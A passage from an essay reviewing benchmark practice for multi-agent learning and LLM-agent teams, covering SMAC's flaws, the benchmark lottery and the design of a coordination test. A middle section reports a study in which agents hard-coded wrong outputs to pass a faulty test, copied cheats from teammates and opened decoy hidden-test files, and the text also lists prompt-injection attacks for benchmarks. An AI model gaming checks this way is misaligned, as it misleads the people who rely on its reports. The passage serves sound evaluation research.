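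Ellis and colleagues had foreseen the difficulty and offered a harder variant of SMACv2, in which only the first agent to spot an enemy is guaranteed to see it. QMIX and MAPPO both did poorly in the strictest setting. They won nearly every battle on some maps when all the agents could see enemies normally, so hidden information clearly matters in that variant.

### Did research practice improve?

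Gorsane and colleagues proposed common rules, including ten training runs per algorithm, a fixed amount of training, and an uncertainty interval for every score. A year later, *How much can change in a year?* (Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2023) added 29 papers published between April and December 2022 to the collection.

Published scores for QMIX still varied widely, except on easy maps that almost any recent algorithm could win. Papers had not become better at reporting uncertainty, and the share that stated their number of test runs had fallen from 75 percent in 2021 to 63 percent. SMAC was still by far the most common test. Encouragingly, researchers had started to replace the easy maps with harder ones.

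The proposed rules came out in September 2022, when the researchers behind most of the 29 papers had probably already finished their experiments. The results therefore show that the problems were continuing, but not whether the rules would work.

*Dispelling the Mirage of Progress in Offline MARL* (Formanek, Tilbury and colleagues, 2024) later found similar problems in offline multi-agent learning, where agents learn only from recordings of earlier play. It looked at five papers from leading venues. Four used the map 2s3z, but no SMAC map appeared in all five. Two papers used incompatible recordings from the map 5m_vs_6m, because one group had modified SMAC. All five claimed to beat a method called multi-agent CQL, but they used that name for several different algorithms.

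Formanek and colleagues then trained simple algorithms on the recordings used in the earlier papers, which came from SMAC and two other environments, and compared the results with those papers' scores. On 35 of 47 data sets, a simple algorithm matched or beat the best published result.

Two features of the comparison favored the simple algorithms. "Matched" includes cases where the difference was too small to be statistically significant, which is common with only five training runs. For each data set, the researchers also compared only the best of their own algorithms. The finding is therefore stronger evidence that the newer methods hadn't proved their advantage than that the simple ones are better. That is still a serious problem for a field in which each paper had claimed an advance.

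The length of training could also decide which algorithm won. On the SMAC map 8m, one algorithm was ahead of another after 25,000 training updates and behind it after 50,000. In offline learning, researchers can't assume they will be able to test agents during training and stop at the best point, so if they don't fix the length in advance, they may pick a winner by accident.

### What papers of 2025 and 2026 use

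SMAC and its successor are still widely used. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls SMAC a standard testbed and uses both versions, along with a foraging game. *Conditional Diffusion Model for Multi-Agent Dynamic Task Decomposition* (2025) uses a similar combination. These choices partly follow the advice of Ellis and colleagues, who recommended testing on several benchmarks because a flaw in one can mislead a whole field. Two examples don't show how much of the field has followed that advice.

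Researchers still test on different SMAC maps. *Shapley Machine* (2025) uses four and *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses six, with only 5m_vs_6m in common. *Overcoming Environmental Meta-Stationarity in MARL via Adaptive Curriculum and Counterfactual Group Advantage* (2025) uses nearly 20 and notes that the earlier papers it lists used between 4 and 11.

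Even the map names have become unreliable. That last paper uses SMAC's names for randomized SMACv2 versions of the maps, so its 8m score isn't comparable with older 8m scores. *Shapley Machine* describes 3s5z as three Stalkers against five Zealots, but on the original map each side has three Stalkers and five Zealots.

Other groups have also built alternatives. *SMAClite* (2023) doesn't need the StarCraft II software, which makes new maps easier to create. SMAC-Hard varies the enemy's strategy, and *MARPO* (2025) uses it because agents that always face the same opponent tend to overfit. *HLSMAC* (2025) adds problems of higher-level strategy. *TABX* (2026) criticizes fixed sets of maps in general and offers a battle simulator that researchers can configure. Each of these fixes a real weakness, but results from one don't carry over to the others. SMAC users now have several successors to choose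 from, whereas language researchers moved from GLUE to a single one.

The old version also has a record of earlier results, which no replacement can offer at first. In October 2026, *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation* tested a new offline method on five of the original maps and three from SMACv2. It followed the choices of earlier papers to keep the scores directly comparable. One of the five original maps was 2s3z, where agents that saw only the clock had matched agents with normal sight in experiments in 2022.

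## What are the risks of setting a standard too early, and what would reduce them?

A standard can outlast the discovery of its flaws, as SMAC did, because authors want to compare new results with old ones. Reviewers also help keep old tests in use. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) say that reviewers fault papers for lacking results on a familiar data set, so authors learn to choose the safe tests. They looked at papers on improving pretrained language models that had more than 500 citations, and all of them had used GLUE.

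In *Benchmarking*, a talk on software research, Sim lists "committing too early" among the dangers of benchmarks, along with closing off other lines of research for a time. Sim considers a field ready for a benchmark when it has many competing approaches, its members already work together, and they have a tradition of comparing results. Research on teams of language-model agents easily meets the first condition but is weaker on comparison, as the incompatible results for ChatDev and MetaGPT illustrate. However, Sim drew these conditions from what successful benchmarks had in common. Without a similar study of failed ones, it's hard to know whether the conditions helped the benchmarks succeed.

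### The case for waiting

One risk is that people will treat a narrow task as a measure of a general ability. Raji and colleagues argue that people make this mistake when they present ImageNet and GLUE as measures of general vision and general language understanding. In their view, the makers of such benchmarks mostly collected whatever tasks were available, without a theory of the ability they wanted to measure. They accept that benchmarks are useful, and point out that the common task method began with narrow practical jobs such as transcribing speech.

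The same could happen with teams. If a test in which agents write software together became the standard, people might call its score a measure of coordination, even though the test would leave out robots that block one another's path and partners with conflicting interests. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) makes a related point about safety, warning that narrow benchmarks can't capture all the ways deployed teams fail and that the science of such systems is still at an early stage.

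The choice of tasks can also decide which method appears to win, a problem Dehghani and colleagues call the benchmark lottery. They took the scores of more than 55 models on SuperGLUE's eight tasks and recalculated each model's average over smaller sets of tasks. Across the 70 possible sets of four tasks, six different models came first, and there were almost 60 different top-three rankings. Many of the models were variants of one design, so small differences in score could easily reorder them. But the problem also appeared when they compared a more varied set of 32 models on VTAB, a suite of 19 vision tasks in three groups. The best model was not the same in all three groups.

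There is evidence of the same lottery in multi-agent learning. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) reports that many algorithms with leading results on SMAC and a simulated football game may do worse than standard baselines on other cooperative tasks. If the field had adopted SMAC as its only standard, researchers could have discarded an algorithm that works better in a warehouse.

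Setting a standard early can also favor older designs, because entrants accumulate tricks for a particular test. On GLUE, researchers found that training a model on MNLI first improved its results on two other tasks, and this soon became common practice. A new kind of model that couldn't use the trick started at a disadvantage. On a multi-agent benchmark, a new way of organizing agents would similarly have to compete with older designs that entrants had tuned for years.

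### Concentration on a few data sets

Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured how concentrated machine learning research had become. They used records from Papers With Code, a website that linked papers to the data sets they used. For each research task, such as face recognition, they calculated the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality best known from income statistics:

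G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n(n − 1)x̄)

Here xᵢ is the number of times papers used data set i, n is the number of data sets, and x̄ is the average number of uses. A value of 0 means papers used all the data sets equally often, and 1 means they used only one. A community that used five data sets 57, 21, 12, 5 and 5 times would have a coefficient of 0.60, which was the median across tasks in 2020. After adjustment for the size and age of each task, the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020, though the trend was weaker in language research.

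Twelve institutions introduced the data sets that accounted for more than half of all data set use. Standard-setting for teams of agents could become just as concentrated, because few organizations can afford the long runs needed to develop and test a standard.

Researchers also borrowed data sets made for other purposes. Only about 7 percent of papers on image generation tested their models on data sets made for that task. AI companies similarly score teams of agents on BrowseComp, a test designed for one agent.

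Koch and colleagues measured how often papers used each data set, but not whether concentrating on a few data sets slowed research. They call some focus "necessary and healthy", because a community has to examine a benchmark closely to learn whether it is any good.

### From a score to "coordinates well"

Validity theory, which comes from psychological and educational testing, offers a way to state what a team's score would have to satisfy before anyone could say that the team coordinates well. Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt it to benchmarks and write the basic idea as

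M ∧ A → I

where M is the measurement, A is a set of assumptions, and I is the conclusion. They divide a broad conclusion into steps, each with its own conditions. The table below applies four of these steps to a team of agents.

| Step | Conclusion | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | The team would score about the same on new tasks from the same source | The team didn't train on the test tasks, which are independent draws and numerous enough |
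| Extrapolation | It would do about as well on other tests of teamwork | Results hold with other tasks, partners, harnesses and metrics |
| Conceptualization | It coordinates well | The tasks require coordination and cover its main forms, and the score reflects coordination |
| Decision | People should use it | The score reflects what users gain, and use of the team is fair and has no harmful wider effects |

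Even the generalization step is often shaky. If two teams each attempt n separate tasks and both succeed at a rate of about p, chance alone can produce a gap between them of up to about

1.96 · √(2p(1 − p)/n)

in 95 percent of comparisons. With 100 tasks and a success rate of 50 percent, that is 14 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points takes about 770 tasks per team. Giving both teams the same tasks usually helps, but not always enough. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) compared set-ups that should have performed alike, using one model on a set of retail customer-service tasks. The confidence interval for the difference ran from −2 to +12 points. Eight of ten recent coordination methods had reported gains no larger than the differences observed in this experiment. This doesn't prove that those gains were due to chance, since the noise may be smaller on other benchmarks or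 with other models, but it does mean that their developers need to measure it.

Freiesleben and Zezulka consider it safer to extrapolate from ImageNet's rankings than from its accuracy scores. For teams of agents, even extrapolating from rankings needs evidence, because a change of partner or harness can reverse a ranking.

The conceptualization step can fail in two ways. A test may leave out part of the ability it is meant to measure, or its score may depend on something else, such as individual skill or the size of the token budget. *CoCoBench* (2026) offers some evidence on the first problem. It tests four parts of coordination: dividing up tasks, doing them in the right order, keeping agents from using the same resource at once, and handing work over. It scored 897 runs by one model, GPT-5.6-sol, on all four parts and found that each score largely added information the others did not.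 If this holds for other models, a test consisting only of handovers would be weak evidence of how well a team shares a scarce tool, and a single coordination score would hide the difference between the two abilities.

A high score could be a valid measure of coordination and still not justify using the team. In Anthropic's experiment, the sellers that agreed on prices coordinated well, but at the buyers' expense.

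### What happens without a standard

The main argument against waiting is that researchers will use some test in the meantime. Zhang argues that tests made for single agents then become the standard by default, and that they "reward compute, not coordination." Zhang also believes the lack of suitable tests affects which training methods succeed. Su and colleagues call for a joint effort to build tests of coordination through language.

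Dehghani and colleagues also warn that, without an agreed standard, researchers can choose a test that suits their method, perhaps without realizing it. They call this "rigging the lottery". Researchers on recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products, have popular data sets but no agreed way to split or score them. In one case, changing the metric changed how the same methods ranked. Researchers who name the same benchmark may also run different tests. Hundreds of papers used the same collection of Atari games to test reinforcement learning, but some used 49 games and others 57, and the rules for when a game was over also differed.

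*PACE*'s review of published comparisons provides strong evidence that single-agent tests can mislead. It is less clear that such tests have misdirected research, because Zhang doesn't show which methods people abandoned or adopted as a result. Developers could also solve part of the problem with less effort than a new standard would take, by adding a comparison at a matched budget to the tests they already use.

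The evidence for waiting has a similar gap. Dehghani and colleagues show that rankings depend on the choice of tasks, and Koch and colleagues show that fields converge on a few data sets, but neither group shows that the fields would have advanced faster without a standard. Vision and language research made rapid progress with one. Rankings would also still depend on the choice of tasks if the field waited, because each author would choose the tasks.

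On balance, the evidence favors a provisional shared test over a permanent standard or no standard at all. The test's name would describe only what it covers, and the test would have a set date for its replacement. Sim recommends starting even smaller, with an agreed comparison and a few sample tasks that groups use to learn about one another's work. The groups add performance measures later, and the early ones can be rough.

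### Cheating that spreads through a team

Teams bring a further risk, because agents can learn from one another how to exploit a flaw in a test. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 preregistered experiments. Agents received programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed that test. They were told not to write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if, for example, its program returned the wrong answer only for that test's input.

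Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid also put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' programs, which an automatic check had labeled "accepted" or "rejected". Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

In the first round, when the team record was still empty and there was nothing to copy, 33 percent of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of 68 single agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents who had an empty team record but not the sentence.

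Cheats still influenced other agents after being caught. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheating programs, but 59 of the 172 agents that were then shown the programs also cheated. Adding a note that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent. Warnings from honest agents worked much better if they came early. After a warning in the team's chat, 20 percent of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82 percent copied one the system had already accepted.

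Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the programs of six neighbors and one agent always cheated. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. But when the agents moved on to a second problem, all of them followed the rule.

The results depend heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so which models cheat more may depend on the setting. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. Vaid's study is strong evidence that cheating can spread, but it doesn't show how often cheating would start in an ordinary benchmark.

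A single flawed check in a benchmark can affect a whole team's score. Agents in a team also don't count as separate pieces of evidence. If 16 agents share a record and one cheat spreads to 15 of them, the result is one observation about a team. Testing agents singly would miss the problem, since the same model seldom cheats when working alone.

### Defenses and what they cost

Zhang makes five recommendations for a multi-agent benchmark:

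1. Report task success, parallel efficiency, the quality of collaboration and the cost of coordinating.
2. Group tasks by the length of the run, at roughly 10, 100 and 1,000 steps, and report each group separately.
3. Run the same task with several topologies.
4. Add controlled attacks, such as hidden instructions in a tool's output, false messages between agents, or false entries in shared memory.
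5. Release the tasks and replayable records of every run, and keep a public leaderboard.

The second, third and fourth recommendations multiply the number of runs. Suppose a benchmark has 30 tasks at each of three lengths, four topologies, and four conditions (one normal and three with attacks), and runs every combination five times. Each system needs 90 × 4 × 4 × 5 = 7,200 runs. At the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average of $1.84 per run, that would cost about $13,000 per system. Large teams of agents could easily cost ten times as much.

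Organizers could save money by using fewer tasks. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) compares ways to choose a subset that ranks agents in the same order as the full benchmark. Choosing tasks of medium difficulty was fairly reliable when there were enough of them, with a rank correlation above 0.87 even in the worst case. Choosing the tasks that best reproduced earlier rankings gave a correlation of 0.99 on one benchmark but 0.48 on another, because the selected tasks suited the earlier agents and not the new ones. A small subset could also leave out one of the forms of coordination.

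Testing several topologies can also lower a team's score for doing badly in a setup nobody would use it in. For example, a team trained to work under an orchestrator may do badly when its members have to talk directly to one another. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) recommends that leaderboards state exactly what they compare and keep incompatible comparisons apart. One ranking could compare models in the same harness and topology, and another could compare complete systems whose developers chose both.

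Attacks show whether one false message can ruin a team's work, but the organizers have to choose which attacks to include. A team might also resist them by distrusting every message, which would make it slow and wasteful in normal use. The organizers therefore need to report results with and without attacks side by side.

Hidden tests make it harder to pass by exploiting a known check. Vaid recommends that a system label work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, but those tests have to cover the right cases. Suppose the correct answer for input 7 is 12, but a faulty visible test requires 13. A program could return 13 for input 7 and the right answer for everything else, and hidden tests on inputs 8, 9 and 10 would not catch it. The hidden tests would have to include input 7, with an independently calculated answer. They also have to be out of the agents' reach, since most of the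 coding teams in Destefanis and Aste's decoy experiment opened a file that looked like the hidden tests. But when tests are secret, outsiders can't find mistakes in them, so everyone has to trust the organizers.

Generated tasks, which Ellis and colleagues used in SMACv2, can be replaced whenever they leak. But the generator has to produce problems with known correct answers, which limits it to fairly regular tasks. If the generator is public, developers can also train on thousands of its examples, so the test tasks would be new to their agents but very similar to the ones they trained on.

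Organizers can set a date in advance for replacing a benchmark with a new version, so that researchers don't spend too long tuning their methods to the old one. *BenCSSmark* (2026), a proposal for social science benchmarks, suggests continually adding data sets to bring in new questions and perspectives. With either approach, new scores can't be compared directly with old ones. Organizers can link two versions by running the same reference teams of agents on both, preferably using open-weight models, which no company can withdraw. But if the teams rank differently on the two versions, no conversion can make the old and new scores equivalent.

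### Publishing the tasks without spoiling the test

Zhang's fifth recommendation, to publish records of runs, conflicts with the need to keep a test uncontaminated. The records would include each agent's role, the messages and tool calls, the time and tokens used, and which inputs came from untrusted sources. Other researchers could then calculate a new measure, such as the share of repeated messages, without paying for the runs again. But a complete record of a successful run contains the task and usually the answer, so training a model on it would contaminate the test.

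Such a record can also contain a cheat that the system accepted. In Vaid's experiments, agents copied such cheats from a shared record. Vaid leaves open whether a cheat in shared memory or training data would have a lasting effect.

A reasonable compromise is for organizers to publish practice tasks at once but keep the scored tasks secret until they retire that version of the benchmark, then release those tasks with all the records. They could also publish a digital fingerprint of the secret tasks at the start, so that anyone could later check that the tasks hadn't changed. Outsiders still couldn't check the scored tasks for errors while the version was in use. Secrecy would also be imperfect, because testing a model that runs on a company's servers means sending the tasks to those servers, and the organizers would have to trust the company not to train on them.

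### One test that combines the defenses

A delivery-planning test could use all of these defenses. Suppose a generator creates a town with depots, trucks, orders and loading bays that hold one truck at a time. Each agent sees the stock and orders of one depot, and the team has to produce a single delivery plan. The task involves all four parts of coordination in *CoCoBench*. The agents must divide the orders, load goods before trucks leave, avoid using a bay at the same time, and pass goods from one truck to another. The test could work as follows:

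1. Organizers generate secret tasks at three lengths. In longer tasks, roads close and new orders arrive while the agents are planning.
2. Every team runs under an orchestrator and with direct messages. A separate ranking admits any topology.
3. In some runs, an unfamiliar agent replaces a member of the team. In others, one depot sends false stock figures.
4. Some tasks include a visible check that no valid plan can pass. Agents can report the faulty check and still get full credit.
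5. A hidden program checks the final plan. The organizers also run a single agent with all the data and a group of separate agents, both on the team's token budget.
6. After a year, a new version replaces the old one, and the organizers publish the old tasks and records.

The results would separately list task success, the four parts of coordination, speed, overhead and the share of plans that passed a faulty check. The generator identifies which checks are faulty, so no language model has to judge whether a team cheated. If a team passed the visible checks on 80 percent of tasks but the hidden program accepted only 60 percent of its plans, only the 60 percent would count.

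This test would still measure delivery planning, and its name should reflect that. Because all the agents have the same goal, it would not measure bargaining or how agents cooperate against outsiders. A program has to check the answer, so the test also leaves out open-ended work such as writing a report together. It includes no human partners, and its trucks can break down only in ways the generator allows for. The organizers could add some of these in later versions, at a higher cost.

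A good benchmark result would not guarantee that a larger team would work. A team of ten agents might plan deliveries well, and a team of thirty might still fail in a way that never occurred in the test. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a review of methods for validating agent systems, concludes that multi-agent benchmarks provide useful data but can't certify that language-model agents will behave well together. Older methods for proving such properties were designed for programs with fixed rules and a limited vocabulary, and they only partly apply to agents that communicate in ordinary language.
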